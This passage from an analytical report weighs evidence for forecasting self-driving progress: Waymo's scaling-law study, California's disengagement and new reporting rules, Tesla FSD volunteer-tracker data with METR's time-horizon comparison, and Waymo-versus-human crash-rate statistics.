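The strongest evidence that driving performance can be forecast comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether planners improve predictably with computing power, as language models do, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models of one basic design, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model learned to predict 11 seconds of movement by several road users from the previous five seconds.

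The team used seven computing budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. For each budget they estimated the best achievable result, and they plotted three kinds of result against computing power: the training loss (how poorly a model predicts recorded movements), the distance errors and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation. All three fell as computing power rose. The curves had the form:

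failures = a × C^b + K

C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and K is a floor that no amount of computing would remove.

For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained the models to drive a car along a given route. In each 30-second simulation, the model made ten decisions a second among road users, some replayed and some reacting. The closed-loop results followed the open-loop ones, which seems to contradict the 2023 findings. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared planners with different designs, sizes and training goals. Their own study changed only the scale of a single design, so little else could make the two kinds of score disagree.

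The definition of failure makes the agreement less surprising. A simulation failed if the car caused a collision, or if it progressed significantly more or significantly less than the human driver had. The models were trained to imitate humans, so the two progress criteria partly measure how well they imitate. A model that imitates better does not necessarily drive more safely, and the published curve counts all three kinds of failure together.

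The range of computing power is also short. The equivalent relationship for language models held over seven orders of magnitude, compared with a little over two here. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore do not claim to have established a law for distance errors or closed-loop failures. The floor matters greatly for a forecast, as some invented numbers show. Both curves below start at 1,000 failures and reach 440 with a hundred times the computing power:

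| Computing power | Failures without a floor | Failures with a floor of 333 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 663 | 600 |
| 100 | 440 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 292 | 376 |
| 10,000 | 194 | 350 |

The two curves differ by at most about a tenth within the measured range. If a company needs fewer than 200 failures, one curve falls below that number with another hundredfold increase in computing power, and the other never does.

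A curve with a floor fitted Waymo's results better than one without. The team suspects that the floor comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and a simplified description of each scene, all of which engineers could change. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar curve in another simulator, where planners that imitated human driving improved with more training data up to about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. A forecaster can therefore expect more computing and data to help, but cannot yet say how far.

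### What an offline score can support in a forecast

A developer who keeps the design, the controller and the test fixed can reasonably use an offline score to predict how the next larger version will perform in the same simulator. The prediction is more reliable if the planner was not trained on the score and the next version uses at most a few times the computing power already tested. Waymo's curves support this use. Computing power is easier to forecast from budgets than from the passage of time, although predicting a date still requires an assumption about how quickly spending will grow.

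Public leaderboards support weaker conclusions. A large difference in PDM score probably indicates a difference in closed-loop driving, but the order of the leading planners may change in another simulator. Continuous measurements of lane position, jerk and speed would help a forecaster notice when a rising score has stopped reflecting better driving.

Forecasters cannot use an offline score to predict when driverless operation will arrive, because the tests are far too small. NAVSIM's main test set has 12,146 scenes of four seconds each, or 13.5 hours of driving. Even if those scenes were typical of ordinary traffic and a planner caused no collisions, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it crashes less than once in 4.5 hours, while most human drivers go years between crashes.

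Current planners do not achieve even that. SafeDrive had the best collision score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 99.5 out of 100, so at least one plan in 200 caused a collision within four seconds. At that rate, a car driving continuously would crash every 13 minutes or less. The planner might do much better on the road, because it could replan and other drivers would brake, or worse, because it would face situations that the test set lacks. To turn such a score into a crash rate, a company would have to record both the score and the crash rate for successive versions of its own software. None of these studies includes results from real roads.

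## Distance between human interventions: California's reports and Tesla's trackers

The best-known measure of automated driving on real roads is the distance a car covers between human takeovers, usually given as miles per disengagement. It has much of what a forecaster wants, since it comes from actual traffic, is on a ratio scale, and has no upper limit. Takeovers are also far more common than crashes, so a company can estimate its takeover rate in weeks instead of years. The measure also seems to have a natural end point, because a car that never needs a takeover can drive without a human.

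### What changes the number besides the software

From 2014, California required companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report every disengagement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the law defined a disengagement as a failure of the technology or a situation in which safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The *Final Statement of Reasons* in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains its new rules describes the duty more broadly. It says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The two documents differ on whether a precautionary takeover counts, so companies probably also differed in which takeovers they reported.

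Safety drivers also differ in how soon they take over. Suppose two companies test identical software that makes ten mistakes in 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, so it reports a disengagement every 10,000 miles. The other's drivers wait to see whether the car recovers and take over only twice, so it reports one every 50,000 miles.

The choice of roads has a similar effect. If the software needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in cities and every 4,000 miles on highways, the average depends on where the company tests:

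| City share of miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,080 |
| 50% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 3,080 |

Bolder drivers and easier roads could together make one company look 14 times better than another with the same software. At METR's 20-month doubling time for Tesla's software, a 14-fold difference equals more than six years of progress.

A count also gives every event the same weight. In October 2021, small rounding errors shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. The crash added one disengagement to the total, the same as when a driver takes over early as a precaution.

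The largest gap was that companies had to report driving under a testing permit but not under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. The reports therefore probably left out most of the driving done by the most advanced cars.

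### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how much could go wrong without appearing in a disengagement report. In August 2023, another state regulator allowed Cruise to run its commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

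On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without a driver after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors decided in 2024 to stop funding the company.

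Cruise did not have to report disengagements for driving under its deployment permit. A full count of disengagements would probably not have helped much, because nobody sat in these cars to take over. The State Assembly notes that the DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic only from news reports and social media. After other vehicles ran into the backs of Cruise's cars, federal regulators also investigated whether the cars were braking too hard, which a car can do without disengaging.

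Good results from supervised testing could not have ruled out the dragging either. A safety driver would almost certainly have taken control when the car hit someone, so the test would have ended before anyone could see what the software would do next. Supervised miles give little information about how a car behaves after something has gone badly wrong, and a driverless car has to handle those situations alone.

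### California's new measures

The DMV ended disengagement reporting in the rules it announced in April, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It said the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included takeovers that reflected operational decisions or cautious safety practices. Stakeholders commenting on the draft rules had also complained that reporting routine takeovers could be burdensome.

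Companies must now report these things instead:

| Measure | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane until a human drives or retrieves it | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | All testing |
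| Crashes | The same events and format as in federal crash reports | Testing and deployment |
| Miles driven | Total distance | Testing and deployment |

These measures would have captured more of Cruise's problems than disengagements did. When a car is immobilised, the company must report how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Hard braking is the easiest event to count consistently because the car's sensors can detect it without human judgement. But the rule doesn't distinguish a good emergency stop, such as one for a child, from a needless stop for a shadow.

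What counts as a system failure is still open to interpretation. If every component works but the car misjudges a gap and the test driver grabs the wheel, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Poor decisions like this are among the failures a forecaster would most want to track, and the old reports at least had a place to record them.

The change also ends a record that began in 2014. Nobody can convert disengagements into hard stops or system failures, so the new figures will take several years to show a trend.

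The new rules also require light vehicles to cover at least 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. This is too short to establish safety, because 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows with 95% confidence only that the car has fewer than one such crash per 17,000 miles or so. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

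Lin and colleagues, who wrote after the rules changed, argue that data can be accurate and useful to a regulator but unsuitable for ranking companies. The DMV had similarly described its disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", under which anyone who compares systems should first state six things: the ability in question, the event counted, the exposure, the operating domain, how the data were produced and what the system is being compared with.

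Federal crash reports list 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California and 237 in Texas, but they omit the miles driven, so these figures mostly show where companies operate their cars. An operator could supply the mileage, but it has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not consider this a reason to reject company data, as long as the company discloses its definitions and methods and outsiders can check the results.

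### Tesla's volunteer tracker

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over. California's disengagement reports excluded systems that need this much supervision. Tesla records how far its cars drive between disengagements but does not publish the figures, so forecasters depend on data from volunteers.

The FSD Community Tracker website collects these volunteers' records. It classes a disengagement as critical if there was a safety issue, such as a likely accident, a missed red light or a car on the wrong side of the road. Choosing the wrong lane or being discourteous to other drivers is non-critical. The volunteers make this judgement themselves. They enter problems on the car's screen during the drive, and the tracker recognises the top contributors each week to encourage them (Fortune, 2025).

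The resulting figures can be hard to reconcile. In January, Fortune (2025) reported 40 miles per critical intervention for city driving, up from 21. A few weeks later, Electrek (2025) gave 489 miles for all roads and 624 for highways on version 13 of FSD. If all three figures counted the same events, volunteers must have driven only about 2% of their miles in cities. The articles more likely used different definitions or different sets of drives.

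### How METR compared driving with other fields

METR used the tracker's data in its July 2025 comparison of progress across nine benchmarks and other sources of results. For most fields, it started from published test scores and fitted the same kind of curve as in its software study. When only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, then searched for the 50% time horizon that would produce the observed score.

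For its driving estimate, METR left out FSD versions with few city or highway miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It then converted distance into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. For example, if a version averages 400 miles between disengagements, its 200 city miles take 6 hours 40 minutes and its 200 highway miles take 3 hours 20 minutes, so its mean time to failure is 10 hours.

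METR then multiplied this mean by the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, to estimate the drive that a car would complete half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour and the mean time to failure is k, the chance of driving for t hours without a failure is:

chance of success = e^(−t/k)

Setting this to one half gives t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. The car in the example has a mean time to failure of 10 hours and a 50% time horizon of 6.9 hours. The horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long drives without failure raise the mean.

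Assuming a constant risk of failure is a simplification, since some drives are harder than others. If FSD failed once an hour on half of all drives and never on the rest, it would average one failure every two hours, and METR's formula would give a 50% horizon of about 1.4 hours. But 62.5% of drives would last that long, so the true 50% horizon would be longer.

The ln 2 step and the assumed speeds affect every version equally, so they don't change the doubling time. They do affect comparisons of horizon length. METR counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task, although the car may spend much of that hour staying in its lane. Reliability also matters far more on the road. By the same formula, a car with a 6.9-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of only six minutes at 99%.

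METR found that time horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months for software, mathematics and science questions, compared with every 20 months for driving. When AI agents operated a computer through its normal interface, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at similar rates. None of the fields showed slower than exponential growth.

Driving was the only field in which METR used results from outside a benchmark. Its slower trend might mean that driving is harder to improve than programming, or that real-world performance generally improves more slowly than test scores. METR did not have the data to distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, forecasters would have reason to distrust the faster benchmark trends.

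Owners choose where to use FSD and whether to report the results. These choices would not distort the trend if they stayed the same, but they may change as the software improves. Progress would look slower than it was if owners began to trust FSD on difficult streets, and faster if they learned which junctions it handles badly and took over before reaching them.

The driving trend covers only Tesla. In other fields, METR tracked the leading systems. It thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not find the data needed to include it. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what those claims meant. The best automated cars may have improved faster or slower than Tesla's.

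### Did the 20-month trend hold?

The most recent detailed figures come from Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post that analyses data extracted from the volunteer tracker. Roth chose the release with the most data from each major version of FSD, and added the tracker's average for version 14 in June 2026:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
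| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

The distance roughly tripled in the three years or so before version 13.2.9 came out in May 2025, a doubling time of about 22 months, which is close to METR's estimate. If the distance had kept doubling every 20 months, it would have reached about 620 miles in June 2026. The tracker's average was three times that, so progress on this measure appears to have sped up greatly with version 14. Roth's own fit, which gives recent versions more weight, has a doubling time of 0.97 years.

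The size of the speed-up is uncertain because Roth's last two figures both describe version 14, yet one is nearly twice the other. Using 1,051 miles for June 2026 instead of 1,950 raises the doubling time over the full four years from about 12 months to about 16. Both doubling times are longer than in METR's trend, but neither is precise enough for a forecast several years ahead.

Early results for a new version are especially unreliable. The tracker's results for version 13 covered only 8,000 miles when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared them. Electrek found that the highway distance between interventions fell from 723 to 624 miles as the total miles recorded almost doubled. Tesla had promised five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions as with version 12.5, but the tracker showed an improvement of about 2.7 times.

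Version 14.1 produced a larger swing. Its early users recorded 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell sharply as more people received version 14. A small sample can explain this swing. If volunteers had driven 9,300 miles with a single critical disengagement, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per disengagement. Roth puts the true value for version 14 at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 miles.

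Roth also checked whether new users had caused the fall, since Tesla gave version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars as a free trial. Excluding people who had driven less than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point, so he concluded that new users had made no difference to the overall results. But half a point can matter when the share is so close to 100%. If it falls from 99% to 98.5%, the share of drives with a critical disengagement rises by half, from 1% to 1.5%. A person with 60 miles of experience is also still a new user, so inexperience may have contributed more than Roth's test suggests.

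Tesla has given owners a reason not to intervene, because its cars count the miles a driver has gone without a manual disengagement. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that some drivers ignore minor violations to protect these streaks. Others stop the car without ending the streak, for example by unbuckling their seat belt or pressing the park button while the car is moving. If volunteers for the tracker do the same, its figures will rise without any improvement in the software, just as they would if test drivers waited longer before taking the wheel.

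The mix of roads has probably had the opposite effect. In a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*) calculates from the company's reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the takeover rates in the example of city and highway testing, this shift would reduce the average distance between takeovers by about 8%. That is small compared with the recorded improvement, and the volunteers' mix of roads may have changed by a different amount.

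### What version 15 means for the tracker

In November 2026, Tesla began to release version 15 and claimed that it had improved the "critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company did not define a critical intervention or give a baseline for the comparison. A 25-fold rise from the tracker's 1,950 miles would give 48,750 miles, an improvement that would take nearly eight years at METR's rate.

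It would also bring FSD to a level Roth had forecast for around 2031. He estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when it reached the equivalent of 48,000 miles between disengagements on Tesla's mix of roads. However, Waymo's staff and Tesla's volunteers may count different events, so equal figures would not show equal ability. Roth's forecast is also less certain than its range of 2030 to 2033 suggests. By 2032, his 90% interval for the number of miles spans a factor of about 100, equivalent to more than six years at his doubling time.

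Volunteers will find it hard to check Tesla's claim. In 2025, Electrek counted 40,000 miles in the tracker for version 13.2.9. If version 15 needed a critical takeover only every 48,750 miles, volunteers would expect to record fewer than one in 40,000 miles, and they would need almost half a million miles to expect ten. The tracker already has this problem with version 14, for which 76% of the volunteers' records contain no critical disengagement. As with METR's longest software tasks, the measure becomes less precise as the systems improve.

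### How many disengagements would have been crashes?

Even a perfect count of critical disengagements would not show when FSD could drive without supervision. A forecaster also needs to know how many of those events would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened. Call this share c. The extrapolation formula then becomes:

months to target = doubling time × log2(c × target miles per crash / miles per critical disengagement)

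As a target, take one injury crash per 265,000 miles, roughly the human rate in the cities where Waymo's driverless taxis operate. The table starts from June 2026 and shows how the forecast changes with c, the starting value and the doubling time:

| Share that would have been injury crashes | 1,950 miles, doubling every 20 months | 1,950 miles, doubling every 0.97 years | 1,051 miles, doubling every 20 months |
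|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.8 years | 6.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 1 in 10 | 6.3 years | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 in 100 | 9 months | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |

At the 20-month doubling time, the choice between the two starting values moves the forecast by about a year and a half, while the choice between the two doubling times moves it by up to five years. The conversion rate matters more than either. Depending on the rate used, someone who accepts the tracker's data and METR's trend could conclude that FSD will reach the target in 2038 or that it already has.

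Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, has set a standard that matches the first row. He said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, which is about 700,000. Reaching that from 1,950 miles would take about 14 years at METR's rate, far longer than Tesla's announced dates allow. The standard is stricter than human performance unless every critical intervention prevents a collision, so Tesla could reasonably remove the driver earlier if it could show that most critical interventions do not prevent one.

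Tesla's crash statistics don't supply the missing share, because they count major collisions. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the company's figures for the year to October 2026. Cars using FSD had 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles, or one every 6 million miles. Tesla includes a collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it, even if the driver had already taken over.

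Roth divided an earlier Tesla figure, 5.3 million miles per major crash, by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and got about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. Tesla's figure covers crashes that happened despite a human supervisor, while the forecast depends on the crashes that the supervisor prevented, so the ratio does not show that only one disengagement in 2,700 would have led to a crash. If drivers became more attentive, Tesla would record fewer crashes and Roth's ratio would rise, even if the software drove no better.

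The share may also change as the software improves. Engineers might first fix mistakes that look alarming but rarely cause harm, so that the remaining ones are more dangerous. If miles per critical disengagement rose tenfold while c rose from 1% to 10%, the distance between would-be crashes would not change, but a forecaster who assumed a constant c would have predicted that it would double 3.3 times.

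Tesla could estimate c better than outsiders can. It could take a random sample of takeovers and simulate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. The result would depend on how realistically the simulator modelled other road users, but even a rough estimate would help. If the range for the share narrowed from between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30, the uncertainty would fall from 6.6 doublings to 1.7. At 20 months per doubling, the range of forecast dates would shrink from 11 years to less than three.

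## Driverless Waymo cars: crash rates compared with human drivers

When a car has nobody at the wheel, forecasters no longer have to guess what would have happened if a human hadn't taken over. Anyone with the crash reports and the mileage can compare the car's record with that of human drivers. Crash rates are the closest thing driving has to an agreed measure of safety, but their main weakness is that serious crashes are rare.

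### The 3/n rule

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without some kind of failure, such as a fatal crash. If the true failure rate is r per mile and failures are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

chance of no failures = (1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of r at which the chance of no failures in n miles, e^(−rn), falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For example, if a fleet drives 3 million miles without a failure, the upper bound is about one failure per million miles.

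The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

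A clean record is the easiest case. Most companies will have some failures, and they want to claim that their cars are better than human drivers. The table gives the miles needed for different goals, all at 95% confidence:

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
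| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of confirming a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can judge its injury rate with about a seventieth of the driving needed to judge its death rate. Larger improvements also take less driving to confirm. Confirming a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, but if the cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, nearly 600 million miles would give the company a good chance of showing that they were safer. For an 80% reduction in injuries, the equivalent distance is about 8 million miles.

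In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) notes that RAND's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, which is not true when the software is updated.

RAND's estimates of how many years the test driving would take are now too long because fleets have grown. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, has held up. Waymo built up its mileage by running a driverless taxi service.

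### How to build a human comparison rate

National crash statistics are a poor comparison for Waymo because its taxis operate in only a few cities. Waymo instead builds its human benchmark from state databases of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties it serves, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones.

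Human crash rates vary greatly by location. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that moved its fleet from Phoenix to San Francisco but still compared it with the Phoenix rate would look far worse than it was.

The comparison also has to use the same unit for humans and Waymo. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so comparing crashes per mile for humans with crashed vehicles per mile for Waymo makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both.

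People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower, instead of 82% lower.

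### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, and counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
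| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

These figures imply about 180 injury crashes, enough for a reliable rate. The rate for serious crashes is based on only about three, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Given chance variation alone, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

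Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica quotes a Waymo update that reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, which is arithmetically correct but is not a reason to expect perfect driving.

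Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to compare death rates. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need to drive slightly farther to reach the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Its rate for these is only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for crashes at intersections. Better software can prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead but has less influence on whether another driver hits it from behind. Waymo's crash rate could therefore level off while its software continues to improve, much as the curves in its planning research flatten towards a floor.

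### The independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024. These reports include many bumps that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

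IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary of the study, gives examples of how the researchers decided which crashes were reportable. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% reportable, including those marked "maybe". Waymo had 89 of the reportable crashes, 64 of them without a human driver.

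Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The 68% reduction depends partly on the researchers' judgement of how many crashes were reportable. If they had counted 30% instead of 22%, and Waymo's total had risen in proportion, the reduction would have been about 56%. Underreporting probably biases the estimated reduction downward, because the human figure includes only crashes that people reported, while the Waymo figure includes those that should have been reported.

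The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although the studies cover different periods and calculate the human crash rate differently. The studies agree less about individual cities. In Waymo's data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%, but IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there for all reportable crashes. One possible reason is that San Franciscans report fewer minor collisions to the police, which would make human drivers look safer on the IIHS measure. A forecast that used a single figure for Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco would miss this difference.

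#### Why the Austin result means little

IIHS also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had covered only about 555,000 driverless miles there. Across the four cities in the study, the human rate works out at about four crashes per million miles. If Austin was similar, Waymo and human drivers would each have had about two crashes over that distance.

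With a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been anywhere from almost 90% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. One fewer crash would have changed the estimate from 4% higher than the human rate to 48% lower. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own data showed 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This comparison uses a different outcome and method, but it covers almost 40 times as much driving.

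#### What federal reports leave out

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the federal reports omit mileage and Waymo, unlike its competitors, voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a rate from the 50 reportable crashes of Cruise cars in the study.

Teoh and colleagues also had to clean the records. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no crash had occurred. Until a change in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers call reading each description "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

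Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Much of that share reflects how much Waymo drives. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

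### Objections to the comparison

Waymo built the most detailed comparison itself, which is a fair criticism, but it draws its crashes from reports that federal law requires, publishes the data for others to check, and has put its methods through peer review. The IIHS result is stronger evidence because outsiders chose the method, though they also had to use Waymo's mileage. The figure for serious crashes deserves the most caution. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and lists it as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% figure to about 90%.

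Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the human rate includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change safety on today's roads. It also points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

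Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. As a rough estimate, if removing all three halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than that halved rate. Removing them would probably reduce injuries by less than half, since alcohol plays a larger part in fatal crashes than in minor ones. The comparison with sober, attentive drivers matters more for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a professional driver, but Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with professional drivers.

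Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure and probably explains some of the reduction in injury crashes. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

#### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff when they encounter a confusing scene. Waymo describes this as giving the car extra information, and says an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The crash rate covers the cars and the remote staff together, so someone judging the safety of the taxi service doesn't need to separate them.

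How often the cars request human help matters to someone forecasting the ability of the software. If two companies have equal crash rates but one company's cars request help every 50 miles and the other's every 5,000, the second company has much better software and can expand with far fewer staff. Waymo's crash data do not include the number of requests. A fall in crashes could come from better software, a lower threshold for requesting help or better-trained assistants, and an outsider could not tell which.

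Remote help may also work less well at higher speeds. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins explains that connection delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels about 31 metres a second, so even a quick answer may arrive after the car has passed the hazard.

#### Failures that are not crashes

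Crash rates leave out many of the things that make people distrust Waymo's cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars have passed school buses while children could be getting off, driven into flooded streets, shut down during a power cut and disrupted traffic on the Fourth of July. Waymo's crash data include collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not cases where a stopped car only delays an ambulance.

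Some of these failures are warnings of future crashes, and others are mainly a nuisance. Regulators and customers respond to both, so Waymo's injury rate alone isn't enough to forecast where it will be allowed to operate.

### The freeway pause

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". On 21 May 2026, the company suspended all freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered closed work zones.

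Waymo's excellent crash record did not predict this. The company leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates it avoided, about 63% were also of types that are rare on freeways, namely collisions between vehicles at intersections and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. A car could be very good at avoiding these and still be mediocre on a freeway, where the difficulties include high-speed merges and lanes that close overnight.

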